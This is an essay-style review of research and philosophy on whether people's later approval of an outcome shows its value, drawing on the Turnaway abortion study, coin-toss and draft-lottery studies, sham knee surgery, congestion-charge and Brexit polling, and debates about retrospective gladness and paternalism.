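Boosts only raise approval, so failing the test is more informative than passing it. If an outcome scores 4 in a large survey, it is worth at most 4, unless resentment or a temporary grievance has lowered the ratings. An outcome that scores 7 could be worth 7 or as little as 1.

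If researchers assign A and B to similar people at random, the gap in approval between the groups equals the gap in value plus the gap in boosts. In the second row of the table, the approval gap is 2, which matches the gap in value. In the third row it is −1, although A is still better by 2. This can happen because random assignment doesn't make the boosts equal, even though it makes the people comparable. So it helps to also use a measure that doesn't depend on approval, such as how much money people owe.

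### Women who obtained an abortion and women whom clinics turned away

Between 2008 and 2010, researchers for the Turnaway Study recruited women seeking abortions at 30 clinics in 21 US states. Each clinic had the latest time limit of any within 150 miles, so a woman it refused had no easy alternative. Because the limits ranged from 10 weeks of pregnancy to the end of the second trimester, one clinic might refuse a woman whom another would have accepted.

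*Perceived abortion stigma and psychological well-being over five years* covers three groups of women who sought abortions. One group of 452 women obtained an abortion within two weeks of their clinic's limit. Clinics turned away another 231 women who arrived up to three weeks past the limit. The third group had abortions in the first trimester. The researchers interviewed the women by telephone after a week, then every six months for five years.

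The women were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and those who arrived after the limit may have noticed the pregnancy later or taken longer to find the money. But the groups were only a few weeks apart in pregnancy, so they are much more alike than women who want an abortion and women who don't.

The Guttmacher Institute's *One Week Later, Women Denied an Abortion Feel More Regret* reports that, after one week, 90% of women who had an abortion near the gestational limit felt relief about it and 41% felt regret. Among women the clinics had turned away, 49% felt relief about being turned away and 50% felt regret.

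Over the following years, both groups came to approve of what had happened, or at least stopped wishing it had gone differently. *Decision Rightness and Emotional Responses to Abortion in the United States* (Rocca, Kimport and colleagues, 2015) followed 667 women for three years after an abortion, some near the limit and some in the first trimester, and a later analysis extended this to five years. According to Steinberg's summary, *Decision rightness and relief predominate over the years following an abortion*, 95% of the women said at each interview that the decision had been right for them, and the predicted probability of saying so after five years was 99%. UCSF's *Five years after abortion nearly all women say it was right decision* (2020) reported that by then 84% had either positive feelings about the abortion or none at all.

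Diana Greene Foster, who led the study, has said that 65% of the women in the other group still wished they could have had the abortion a week after being refused it. Only 12% did after the birth, and 4% after five years.

By the approval criterion, therefore, neither group's outcome was a failure, even though the outcomes were opposites. We can't compare 95% with 4% directly, because the questions were different. The women who had abortions said whether their decision was right, while the others, who had not chosen their outcome, said whether they wished for a different one. A mother may still think the clinic was wrong to refuse her even if, like Harman's woman who gave birth at fourteen, she doesn't wish away the child she has.

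The groups did differ on other measures. Economists who matched participants to their credit records found that women the clinics had turned away fell further behind on their debts and had more bankruptcies and evictions. *Risk of violence from the man involved in the pregnancy* reports that physical violence by that man declined over time among women who had an abortion, but not among those who carried the pregnancy to term.

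Differences in how the women felt did not last as long. *Perceived stress and emotional social support among women* (Harris, Roberts and colleagues, 2014) found that women denied an abortion were more stressed soon afterwards than women who had obtained one, but found no difference in the longer term. The groups' mental health also became similar. So someone who only asked the women how they felt would have missed hardships that appeared in their credit records years later.

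Those hardships alone can't tell us how the two outcomes compare overall, because no credit record could measure what the child comes to mean to its mother. But they show that approval can be nearly universal in a group that has lost something substantial.

Critics have also questioned the approval figure for women who had abortions. *The Effects of Abortion Decision Rightness and Decision Type on Women's Satisfaction* describes a separate survey in which most of the women who agreed that abortion had been right "given my situation" also indicated that they would have preferred to give birth. The critics suggest that some women say "right" only to affirm a choice they can no longer change. The Turnaway Study can't rule this out, because its first interview took place a week after the abortion, when any boost to approval might already have been present. But a woman can consistently say that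 abortion was right in her situation and that she would have preferred to have the baby if she had had more money or support.

Many women are also missing from the results. Fewer than four in ten of the eligible women agreed to take part, and about four in ten of those who gave a first interview had dropped out five years later. If 95% of the remaining 60% approved, but only half of the dropouts would have, approval among everyone first interviewed would be 77%. Dropouts distort comparisons between the groups less, as long as similar women left each one.

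### Tossing a coin over a major decision

The economist Steven Levitt set up a website that offered to toss a coin for people who couldn't decide whether to make a change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship. Heads meant making the change and tails meant not making it. About 22,500 people accepted, according to 80,000 Hours' *Randomised experiment*, and Levitt asked them two and six months later what they had done and how happy they were out of 10.

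*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021) studied people who used a coin toss to help them make an important decision. They didn't have to follow the result, and many didn't, but people were more likely to make a change if the toss favored one. Six months later, those whose toss favored a change were also happier and more satisfied with their decisions than those whose toss favored no change.

Levitt could compare everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails. Comparing people who changed with people who didn't would have been misleading, since the bolder or unhappier ones may have been readier to change however the coin landed. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 50% of the heads group and 40% of the tails group quit their jobs, and that the heads group ends up happier by 0.2 points on average. The coin changed the behavior of only one person in ten, so quitting must have made those people happier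 by about 0.2 ÷ 0.1, or 2 points, on average. This calculation assumes that the coin affects happiness only by changing what people do. It would be wrong if, say, people felt guilty about ignoring the coin.

If people came to approve equally of whatever they did, the two groups would have been equally satisfied. The difference suggests that approval can be used to tell a better outcome from a worse one, at least when people could have chosen either outcome themselves.

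It might also reflect unequal boosts, as in the last row of the table, because quitting a job is harder to reverse than staying in one. The happiness question is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't mention the decision, and the people who changed scored higher on that too. But people might have been more willing to answer Levitt's emails if their big change had gone well. He tried to check their answers by also surveying friends or relatives they had named.

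The result applies to people undecided enough to consult a coin. Many of them may have been putting off a change they already had good reason to make. It doesn't follow that someone who is fairly sure she wants to keep her job would be happier if she left it.

### A low number in the draft lottery

In December 1969, the US government drew birth dates to set the order in which it would call young men to fight in Vietnam. A man whose date came up early got a low number and was likely to be called. He had not chosen his number and could not change it, so one might have expected him to look for merits in the war.

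*Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker, 2011) used a survey that interviewed members of the high school class of 1965 before and after the Vietnam draft lottery. Men with low numbers, who were more likely to be drafted, became more antiwar, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than men with high numbers. These effects appeared only among men who had been bound for college. The men with low numbers still thought worse of the war in 1982 and 1997, according to The New Republic's *The Lottery That Made Some Boomer Men Liberal*.

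A man with a low draft number could not change it, but he was not certain to go to Vietnam. He could seek a deferment, fail the medical or hope that the war would end first. People in the speed-limit experiment resented a restriction that was likely but not certain, and these men were in a similar position. The men also answered questions about a government policy, not about how their own lives had turned out. A veteran might be glad of the friends he made in the army and still be angry about the war.

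Men with high and low draft numbers were judging the same war. On average, they had started with the same evidence about whether it was just or could be won, so better judgment on one side can't explain the difference in their views. A low number may have led some men to read more about the war, but it also gave them a personal reason to oppose it. When people rate a public policy, then, their approval may partly measure how much it burdens them rather than its value to everyone.

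The main analysis covered only about 260 people. The draft lottery was also not properly random, because birth dates late in the year were more likely to get low numbers. *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Draft Lottery Numbers* (2017) explains this flaw but defends using the lottery in research. Later work on the draft found no long-term effects on political attitudes, which casts doubt on whether the men's views lasted into the 1990s.

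### Satisfied patients after sham surgery

Surgeons often treat knee pain in middle-aged patients by trimming a worn meniscus, the pad of cartilage that cushions the joint. In the Finnish trial FIDELITY, surgeons trimmed the meniscus in some patients and only pretended to in others, and the patients didn't know which had been done. *Arthroscopic partial meniscectomy for a degenerative meniscus tear* reports the results after five years.

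| | Real surgery (68 patients) | Sham surgery (74 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78% | 84% |
| Reported improvement | 81% | 88% |
| Returned to normal activities | 78% | 76% |
| Still had mechanical symptoms, such as catching or locking | 29% | 12% |

The differences in the first three rows are small enough to be due to chance. The difference in mechanical symptoms probably isn't, and it favors the sham operation, even though doctors often recommend the real operation to relieve those symptoms.

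A hospital that surveyed only the patients who had the real operation would have found nearly four in five satisfied, and would have had good reason to keep operating. Only the comparison group showed that trimming the meniscus had contributed little or nothing to their satisfaction.

The 84% doesn't measure the acceptance boost, because many of the patients' knees probably did get better. People tend to seek surgery when their pain is at its worst, and pain of this kind often eases without treatment. Expecting to improve may also have helped. Some patients may have talked themselves into feeling satisfied because they had gone through an operation, but the trial can't show how many because it had no group without one.

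These patients could be right about how their knees felt and still be wrong about the surgery. In the model, a patient's rating of 9 might accurately reflect what her knee is worth to her, but if the knee would have been worth 9 without the operation, the operation added no value. Few patients missed the five-year follow-up, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the result.

### Congestion charges in Stockholm and New York

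Governments rarely introduce policies by lottery, so researchers usually have to compare opinion polls from before and after a policy began. If approval rises, people may have learned that the policy works, or they may have accepted it because it was already in place. The people answering may also have changed, as some voters died or moved away and others replaced them.

Stockholm's congestion charge is one of the best-documented cases. In 2002 the city's Social Democratic mayor promised not to introduce road tolls. After the election, the Social Democrats needed the Green party's support to govern nationally, and the Greens demanded a trial of the charge in return. Drivers began paying to cross into or out of the inner city in January 2006. The trial ended before a referendum that September, which the charge's supporters narrowly won, and the charge returned permanently in 2007. Eliasson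 (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compares six surveys that asked people how they would vote.

| Year | Stage | Would vote yes, excluding "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Shortly before the trial | 34% |
| 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | Charge back permanently | 65% |
| 2010 | In force | 67% |
| 2011 | In force | 68% |

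New voters can't explain much of this, since support rose by 19 percentage points in about a year. The 2007 and 2010 surveys covered only the city, but that can't explain much of it either, since support there was only about 3 points higher than in the surrounding county.

Learning seems a more promising explanation, but people's beliefs about the charge's effects hardly changed as support rose. Traffic into and out of the inner city fell by about 22%, and congestion by 30% to 50%, more than expected. Yet only slightly more people thought the charge reduced congestion once it had started. Between 2006 and 2007, support rose by another 12 points while those beliefs stayed the same, and by 2011 they had returned to roughly their 2004 level. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among those who paid the charge often, support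 rose from 15% to 53%.

People could also have learned that the charge was less trouble than they had feared. Eliasson accepts that this happened but doubts that it explains such a large rise in approval, especially among people who never paid. His figures on driving suggest that it mattered for some. Private car trips across the boundary fell by about 30%, but drivers' own accounts added up to a fall of only 5% to 10%. If drivers didn't notice most of the change in their habits, it can't have been much of a sacrifice. In that case the charge was worth more to them than they had expected, and their higher approval was partly accurate.

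Acceptance probably played a part too. Eliasson points out that people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Before the charge, a driver compares the money she will lose with the time she might save. Once she is used to paying, removing the charge would mean losing that time, so she may value the same minutes more highly. Eliasson gives more weight to a change in how people thought about the charge, which they tended to see at first as a tax or a restriction and later as a measure to protect the environment. The share of newspaper articles that were favorable also rose from 3% to 42%.

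The timing only partly fits acceptance. The first large rise came during the trial, when everyone knew that a referendum could abolish the charge. Judging by the laboratory studies of certainty and reversibility, approval should have risen slowly then. The second rise came after the charge had become permanent, and people's beliefs about its effects did not change, so it looks more like acceptance.

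Helsinki and Lyon, which had not introduced congestion charges, offer a rough comparison with Stockholm. Their residents had similar concerns about traffic and the environment, and their opinion of congestion charges was about the same as Stockholm's before its trial. This makes it more likely that living with the charge changed minds in Stockholm, but it doesn't show how.

Asking people whether they had changed their minds would not have helped either, because many had forgotten that they once thought differently. In 2006, 29% said they had become more positive about the charge that year. In 2007, only 13% remembered becoming more positive during 2006, although the share intending to vote yes had gone up by 19 points.

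Public support for congestion charges doesn't always keep rising. Gothenburg introduced a charge in 2013, and *The Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support there declined over the years while support in Stockholm increased. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support initially grew after the charges began but fell slightly after the systems were revised. Drivers who have accepted one price may object again when it changes.

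New York's charge for driving into the busiest part of Manhattan began in January 2025. In *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap*, Kessler (2026) writes that polls turned in the charge's favor almost immediately and that traffic in the zone now moves 11% faster. Kessler runs a group that campaigned for the charge, but the early change in the polls resembles the one in Stockholm.

The growth in support for New York's congestion charge is even harder to interpret, because the charge and the politics around it changed at the same time. Trotter (2026) recounts in *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing* that the state's governor paused the plan before it started, brought it back with a lower toll, and became its most visible defender after President Trump attacked it. Some New Yorkers who opposed the original toll may have found the lower one reasonable. Others may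 have come to support the charge because Trump opposed it. Both could happen without anyone learning that the charge worked or resigning themselves to it. Trump's opposition also meant that the charge's future was still uncertain while support was growing.

### Why Britain did not come round to Brexit

Brexit went the other way. In August 2016, a few weeks after the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union, the polling company YouGov found that 46% of people thought the decision was right and 42% thought it was wrong. By June 2026, only 29% thought it was right and 58% thought it was wrong, according to Kellner (2026), in *Ten years after the Brexit referendum*. (Peter Kellner is a former president of YouGov.)

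Kellner's *Brexit is less popular than ever* dates the turn in opinion against Brexit to early 2018, two years before Britain left. The gap between opponents and supporters narrowed after Boris Johnson won the December 2019 election, which made leaving all but certain, and widened again after the pandemic. The narrowing could be a small acceptance boost like the one Laurin found after Trump's inauguration, but a popular new government might have had the same effect.

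Much of the long-term change came from new voters replacing older ones. Older people had been far more likely to vote Leave, and many have since died, while most people who have reached voting age since the referendum oppose Brexit. In *Will support for Brexit become extinct?*, Frese, Härkönen and Hix estimate that this replacement accounts for about 35% of the fall in support between 2016 and 2022. They calculated how support would have changed if each generation's views had stayed the same and only its size had changed. Among people born in 1954 or earlier, support in 2022 was about the same as just after the referendum.

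A table in Encompass' *The UK and closer ties with the EU* gives a similar answer by a different method.

| Millions of voters | Remain or rejoin | Leave or stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum, 2016 | 16.1 | 17.4 |
| After deaths and new voters | 16.8 | 14.7 |
| After people changed their minds, 2025 | 19.8 | 11.7 |

Leave began 1.3 million votes ahead. Deaths and new voters alone would have put the other side ahead by 2.1 million, a shift of 3.4 million. People changing their minds added another 6 million, which brought the other side's lead to 8.1 million. Deaths and new voters therefore account for 3.4 million of the total shift of 9.4 million, or about 36%. Someone who read the polls as a record of individual regret would have overestimated how many people had changed their minds.

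Still, many Leave voters had changed their minds. In 2026, 23% thought the decision was wrong and another 13% weren't sure, while only 6% of Remain voters had switched sides. A plausible reason is that Leave voters learned from the results. In 2017, 57% of them expected the economy to improve and immigration to fall, according to NatCen research that Kellner cites. By 2024, most Leave voters felt that those hopes had not been met.

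In 2025, 68% of Leave voters nevertheless still thought their choice had been right (Smith 2025, *Nine years after the EU referendum*). Some presumably valued leaving for its own sake and had got what they wanted. Others may have been defending a decision they had argued about for years. Voters under 25, who were too young to vote in 2016 and so had no decision to defend, oppose Brexit by ten to one. But young people were already more pro-European in 2016, so the gap isn't a measure of rationalization.

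If acceptance adds to approval, Brexit's low ratings are stronger evidence against it than equally high ratings would have been in its favor. Acceptance may have stayed low because Remain voters had not chosen to leave, politicians kept arguing about it, and the country could in principle rejoin. People may also have blamed Brexit for some of the discontent caused by the pandemic and several unpopular governments in the same years. This may add noise to the ratings that a larger survey can't remove, because it affects everyone at once. There is also no way to compare the ratings with those from a Britain that stayed in the EU.

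Even clear disapproval of an outcome doesn't show what people would choose now. In July 2025, YouGov found that 54% of voters supported rejoining the EU and 32% opposed it. When YouGov added that Britain might have to take part in policy areas it used to be exempt from, support fell to 36% and opposition rose to 45%. Many people who think leaving was a mistake apparently want the membership Britain had before 2016, which may no longer be available.

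## Is expected gladness a good reason to act?

People also base decisions on the approval they expect later. Someone who can't decide whether to take a job may choose whichever option she expects to be glad she chose. Parents and doctors reason similarly when they tell someone who objects that she will thank them later. This reasoning can fail even without rationalization, because philosophers have found cases in which a person who sees her past clearly would still be glad she made the worse choice.

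### A paper, a movie and a baby

Harman describes choosing one evening between working on a paper and going to a movie. She realized that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. This seems like good reasoning. But a fourteen-year-old thinking of having a baby could reason the same way. If she conceives now, she will have a child she loves, and she won't wish she had waited. Hardly anyone would conclude that she should conceive now, when a baby would disrupt her education and she is not ready to be a good mother.

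The girl's mistake is hard to find because her prediction is correct. Harman sets aside cases in which the later gladness would be unreasonable, such as when someone takes a drug that makes them happy with terrible choices. The girl will love her child, and no one will have misled her about it.

Harman suggests that this kind of reasoning is appealing because of a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Suppose a person reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer something to be true, and that she will then be at least as good as she is now at knowing the facts and judging what matters. According to the principle, she should prefer it now.

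Some philosophers defend a similar principle for beliefs. If you know that tomorrow, with better evidence, you will be 90% sure of rain on Saturday, it seems you should be 90% sure today. You can treat your future self as an expert because you are both trying to work out whether it will rain on Saturday. Harman argues that preferences have no such fixed target, because what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves, and that changes over time.

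The girl has no child to love at fourteen, so she should decide by how well her life and her child's would go. By twenty she has a son and can reasonably refuse to wish him away, even if she knows that waiting would have been better. She would be mistaken to act on that preference at fourteen, because it becomes reasonable only once he is born.

Harman rejects the rule that a person who knows that another outcome would have been better ought to prefer it. Without that rule, the mother's preference for her actual life doesn't show that love has warped her judgment. Suppose she would rate her actual life at 6 and the life she gave up at 8. She can give both ratings accurately and still say that she wouldn't change anything. If she were asked in a survey only whether she was glad, she would give the same answer as a woman who had chosen the better life.

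Preferences can also reasonably change without any new attachment. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, you will have either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday, you would prefer the Sunday operation. Suppose you then wake up on Sunday morning and can't remember whether you had the Saturday operation. You would hope that you had, because the pain would be over. Some people call this hope irrational because they think a preference that is reasonable on Sunday must have been reasonable on Thursday too. If Harman is right, the preference can be reasonable on Sunday even if it wasn't on Thursday.

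### Being glad either way

The girl's mistake seems to have a simpler explanation. If she waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will love that child and be glad she waited. Since she would be glad either way, the same reasoning supports both conceiving now and waiting. Sunstein's Mary, who would like whichever health plan her employer made the default, is in a similar position.

Harman agrees that this shows the reasoning is flawed, but thinks it doesn't show what the flaw is. When people expect to be happy with either of two options, they usually conclude that either choice is fine. So the girl could claim only that conceiving now would be reasonable because she would be glad she did. She could say the same about waiting without contradicting herself. But it would still be false that conceiving now is reasonable, because her life would go so much better if she waited, and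 an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see that.

Comparing how glad a person would be with each outcome wouldn't help. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely managing to balance work, money and family. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will find the thought of life without it unbearable. If she doesn't, she may be mildly glad that she was sensible. Choosing the outcome she would approve of more would therefore mean having the child.

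A stricter rule would be to act only if you would be glad you did and would regret it if you didn't. None of these examples counts against this rule, because in each of them the person would be glad either way. Harman still doubts it, because if love can make it reasonable to be glad of a bad decision, some kind of aversion might make it reasonable to regret a good one. She considers torture but finds no convincing case, and she leaves the question open. A mother who accepted torture to save her child's life, for example, could hardly regret it.

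### When gladness is still evidence

Harman still thinks she was right to work on her paper. Working was the better use of the evening, which is also why she would be glad of it the next day. Her gladness was a sign that working was the right choice, but didn't make it right. In her view, expected gladness is usually a good sign, but people should discount it when they can see that it comes from something else, such as misleading evidence, love for a particular person, or an inability to identify with the person they would otherwise have become.

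In one of Harman's examples, a recruit decides to join the Army Reserves in peacetime. She now enjoys challenging authority, but she expects that the army will make her tougher and more respectful, and that she will come to value these changes. By the time she approved of her decision, the army would have shaped her values. The woman who moved to a new city may have changed too. If after five years she can't imagine being the person who stayed, that may be enough to make her glad she left, whether or not leaving was better for her.

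Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, asks whether we can trust what people tell us about their own lives. She imagines Cecile, who finds it hard to picture being a parent and so asks parents whether having children made their lives better. Some may say yes only because they can't wish their children away. Harman recommends asking them why. If a mother's main reason is that she would otherwise not have had her daughter, Cecile should give her answer little weight. If the mother can describe what she gained and lost, and what her life might have been like without children, her answer is better evidence.

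The same follow-up question would improve an approval survey, but perhaps not by much. In the choice blindness experiments, people gave convincing reasons for choices they had never made. A parent who has rationalized the decision might also sincerely give a thoughtful account of its benefits and drawbacks.

### The dispute about deafness

Harman's most controversial example is a baby named Stevie, who is born deaf. His parents could give him a cochlear implant, which would enable him to understand speech. If they don't, he will probably become a happy deaf adult, with friendships and interests shaped partly by his deafness. His parents will love him as he is and be glad they left him deaf. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway. She argues that deafness limits a person's life in important ways, and that deaf culture, though valuable, doesn't make up for this.

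Many deaf people would disagree, as would philosophers such as Barnes, who regards disability as a "mere difference". Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, replies that closing off some possibilities doesn't make the remaining ones worse. Harman would need to show that the losses outweigh what deaf people gain, which Howard thinks she has not done. Howard adds that implants don't provide normal hearing, and that people disagree about what counts as success. Medical researchers often measure success by spoken language, while deaf advocates also count signing. A child whose implant kept him from learning to sign might end up with poorer language overall.

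Harman can give up this premise and keep much of her argument, because the fourteen-year-old's case is enough to refute Reflection for Desires. But she also concludes that people can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they should care about. The fourteen-year-old's case can't establish this stronger conclusion, because early motherhood is better for the child she actually has, who would not otherwise exist, and she should care about that. Stevie would exist either way, so his case could establish the stronger conclusion, but only if deafness is worse for him.

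*Personal Value, Biographical Identity, and Retrospective Attitudes* gives an example that doesn't depend on any view of disability. Golub's parents stayed in Romania after the 1989 revolution, though they might have emigrated to France. Golub thinks growing up in France would probably have been better, but is still glad the family stayed. Golub prefers the actual life for Golub's own sake, not as a sacrifice for anyone else's benefit.

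A skeptic could call this preference status quo bias, the tendency to favor whatever one already has. Golub thinks the preference is rationally permissible but doesn't expect to persuade people who see it as a mistake. Golub also thinks regret is sometimes reasonable. In another of Golub's examples, Sonya fails to get into any economics PhD program and a few months later is stuck in a dull office job. She can reasonably wish that a program had accepted her.

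According to Golub, people are content with a less good life because of their attachments and their commitment to the identity their history has given them. Sonya has presumably had little time to become attached to the life she got. Attachment that grows with time would help explain why regret tends to fade. It also means a survey taken several years after an event may in one respect be a worse guide than one taken after a few months, even if people have learned more in the meantime.

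### Affirming a past that one can't justify

In *Précis of The View from Here*, the philosopher R. Jay Wallace (2016) asks how far back this kind of gladness should extend. He argues that people who are deeply attached to something are committed to affirming whatever was necessary for it to exist, and by affirming an event he means preferring that it happened. A mother who loves her child therefore has to affirm her decision to conceive, even if it was a bad one. Wallace insists that this doesn't justify the decision after the fact.

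Thomas Nagel's review of *The View from Here* in the London Review of Books illustrates the difference between being glad that something happened and thinking it was right. A friend promises to drive you to the airport but doesn't turn up, and you miss your flight. The plane crashes and everyone on board dies. You can't wish that your friend had kept the promise, but your friend was still wrong to break it.

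We can sometimes welcome an event without affirming its causes. If a firefighter rescues your children from a fire you carelessly started, you can celebrate the rescue and still regret the fire, because you would have preferred that neither had happened. A mother, by contrast, doesn't wish she could undo both her decision and her child's existence.

Wallace also discusses a case from Bernard Williams, loosely based on the painter Gauguin, in which an artist abandons his wife and children and does his best work in the South Seas. Williams thought the artist's success could justify the decision, at least from the artist's own point of view. Wallace disagrees, because the family still has a complaint against the artist. He thinks the artist should both affirm and regret what he did. An approval survey would have trouble recording both attitudes. If the artist had to give a single rating out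 of 10, he might choose 5, which would look like indifference. If the survey left out his family, it would miss the people with the most reason to disapprove.

Wallace applies this reasoning to much earlier events. Suppose two of your ancestors met in a refugee camp during a pointless war. If you love someone who descends from them, you may be committed to affirming the war. Wallace accepts this and calls his conclusion a modest form of nihilism. Nagel finds it extravagant and suggests a kind of statute of limitations, under which we can take the distant past as given.

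The approval criterion has a similar problem when an outcome affects who is born. Many people who suffered in the war will have died before anyone could survey them, and many of those who can answer would not exist without the war. But they can be glad to be alive without thinking well of the war, so it matters whether they are asked about their lives or about the war. Under Nagel's limit, they could answer the two questions separately, whereas Wallace's argument seems to make one answer depend on the other.

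In *Retrospection*, Setiya (2016) gives another reason why rational people may prefer what actually happened. He argues that it can be rational to respond more strongly to the facts that give us reasons than to the mere knowledge that such reasons exist. The woman who moved knows her new friends and the jokes they share. If she had stayed, she would have made other friends, but she can think of them only as "other friends". She could therefore rationally care more about the life she has, even if she accepted that the other life would have been somewhat better.

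In *A Philosopher's Advice for Managing Midlife*, Setiya turns this into advice for people who regret their past. He suggests they focus on the particular ways their lives are good rather than on the abstract possibility of having done better. The advice may be sensible, but someone who follows it before answering an approval survey will probably give a higher rating. Golub doubts that a lack of detail is the main explanation, and would expect to remain glad of the life in Romania even after learning everything about the one in France.

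*The Ethics of Existence* (Setiya 2014) considers a choice about when to conceive. A doctor tells you that any child you conceive in the next two months will have a serious, incurable disability. The child would have a good life but face hardships, and you have no urgent reason to conceive now. Suppose you do so anyway. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Setiya argues that people should often affirm such decisions afterwards because of the moral impact of the child's existence. He denies that love or attachment explains this. If he is right, even people who don't love the child may have reason to be glad that you didn't wait.

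These philosophers disagree about where the later preference comes from, but all of them think that a person can know the relevant facts, reason well and still be glad about something that was a mistake or left her worse off. If they are right, some of the acceptance boost in the earlier model is reasonable and would remain even if people had no biases.

### "You'll be glad I did it"

Howard is mainly interested in decisions that people make for others, especially their children. When a mother tells her son that he will be glad he took piano lessons, she may be claiming only that it is acceptable to make him go, not that lessons are the best possible use of his Wednesday afternoons. Howard asks whether the son's future gladness could support even this weaker claim.

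The question is part of a longer debate about paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. Dworkin's *Paternalism* begins with John Stuart Mill's principle that power over others is legitimate only for self-protection. Dworkin thinks parents may restrict their children, but only within a moral limit. He compares parental paternalism to a bet that the child will eventually recognize the restrictions as wise, and calls this recognition "future-oriented consent".

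In *Justifying Paternalism*, Carter (1977) bases a more general theory on actual consent. The consent can come before or after the interference, and in some cases it is enough that the person would consent if asked. According to the philosopher Eric Chwang, critics objected so strongly that later writers mostly treated the idea that later consent can justify interference as "dead in the water". He tries to revive it by arguing that each of the main objections applies either to both prior and later consent or to neither.

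Howard sees several advantages in asking what a child will come to endorse. Asking this makes parents consider the child's own attitudes, which is useful when people disagree about what is good for children. It also helps parents whose child will have experiences they can't imagine. Hearing parents can't know what it is like to grow up deaf, but they can ask deaf adults whether they are glad about the decisions their own parents made.

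Someone can accept a decision's results without endorsing the decision. Howard imagines a father who gambles his child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be delighted with the money and still think the father was wrong to take the risk. A survey with questions only about the outcome would miss that criticism.

Even real endorsement can mislead, though. Howard retells a supposedly true story about an old man from the Fratellini family of clowns. When he was a child, his father broke his legs so that he would walk in a funny way. The old man spoke of this with gratitude on French television. His father could have predicted that gratitude, especially if his own father had done the same to him, but he clearly had no right to break his son's legs.

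One explanation is that the father's action produced the approval that was supposed to justify it. The philosopher John Rawls raised a similar objection with the example of a psychiatrist who uses shock therapy to change a patient's philosophical beliefs. The patient later endorses both her new beliefs and the treatment. The psychiatrist can defend the treatment by saying that she will be glad of it, but his only explanation for her gladness is that he treated her.

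Howard thinks this objection is too broad, because it would also discount people's approval of their schooling, which gave them some of the values behind that approval. In Howard's view, it matters how the approval came about. Approval that the treatment simply implanted justifies nothing, but a patient's approval may count for something if she has developed values over time and can defend them, even though the treatment helped to cause that approval.

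The old clown could probably have defended his values too, so Howard recommends also predicting how the person would feel if you did the opposite. The father meant to leave his son with few careers besides clowning, and people with few options often adapt their wants to what is available, so he couldn't be sure that his son's gladness would be more than acceptance of a bad situation. His son would also have been glad if he had left the boy's legs alone, and the father would have had no such reason to doubt that gladness.

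The results depend on the case. (Milo is the bored hero of *The Phantom Tollbooth*, who always wants to be wherever he isn't.)

| Decision | Attitude if done | Attitude if not done | What the comparison supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the paper | Glad | Not glad | Working |
| Break the boy's legs | Glad, but possibly only from adaptation | Glad | Leaving his legs alone |
| Give Stevie the implant | Glad | Glad | Neither option |
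| Send Milo to school | Wishes he had stayed home | Wishes he had gone | Neither option |

Howard says a tie means that the parents must decide on other grounds, not that both options are permissible. Likewise, the fourteen-year-old would be glad either way but should clearly wait. The method is therefore least useful for people who can come to accept anything, because their cases will always end in a tie. It also requires a prediction about the option not chosen, so parents can't learn enough from a survey of children whose parents all made the same choice.

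Later disapproval isn't always decisive either. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* discusses interfering with people whose ability to decide is impaired, using the example of someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If you stop him and he later condemns you, you were still justified, as long as you didn't know he would object. But you shouldn't stop him again now that you know he objects.

### What psychiatric patients say afterwards

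Involuntary hospital admission applies the idea of later consent to adults, many of whom object strongly at the time. In the American study described earlier, about half of the patients who had said they didn't need to be in hospital later said that they had needed it, but few of them seemed grateful. That study included voluntary patients, but studies limited to involuntary patients have also found that many, but far from all, come to approve of their admission.

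In *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months*, Priebe and colleagues (2010) surveyed patients in 11 European countries. After one month, between 39% and 71% of patients, depending on the country, thought their admission had been right. After three months, the range was 46% to 86%. In an earlier study in England, *Patients' views and readmissions 1 year after involuntary hospitalisation* (2009), 40% of the patients interviewed after a year considered their admission justified.

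These figures don't support telling every patient that they will be thankful later. In the English study, that prediction would have been wrong for most of the people who answered. Only about a quarter of the study's 1,570 patients gave both interviews, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 10%, if none of the others approved, to about 85%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wide enough to be a reason not to rely on the 40%.

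Patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to approve of their admission a year later. The hospital may have been better able to help these patients. But some may have been judging how kindly the staff treated them rather than whether they needed to be there.

Rawls's objection is complicated to apply to psychiatric treatment, which is often meant to change what patients think. Suppose a woman refuses to eat because she believes her neighbors are poisoning her food. If she recovers and says she was wrong about the neighbors, treatment has helped produce her approval by restoring her ability to judge, so her approval is good evidence that she needed help. If she says only that the doctors must have known best, her approval is weaker evidence, since she may have come to accept what she couldn't prevent.

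To apply Howard's comparison, researchers would also need to survey people whom doctors had considered admitting but sent home. Some of them would probably be glad of that decision too. Others might have died before they could be surveyed, so researchers would need to count deaths and other harms as well.

### Better off by their own judgment

A nudge interferes much less than a hospital order because people can ignore it. Even so, Sunstein's test, that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves", raises many of the same problems. Sunstein thinks the test works well when people already know what they want and a nudge helps them get it, as a GPS device helps a driver reach a destination. He thinks it also works when people struggle with self-control and welcome some help. He admits that it may give no clear answer when the nudge itself shapes what people want, as with Mary's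 health plan.

In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2017), the economist Robert Sugden questioned the appeal to self-control, doubting that people who eat unhealthily generally regard this as a failure by their own standards. Sunstein responded that many people readily admit to self-control problems. That is some evidence for Sunstein's view, but a person can admit to eating too much without thinking that last night's dessert was a mistake or wishing that someone had hidden it.

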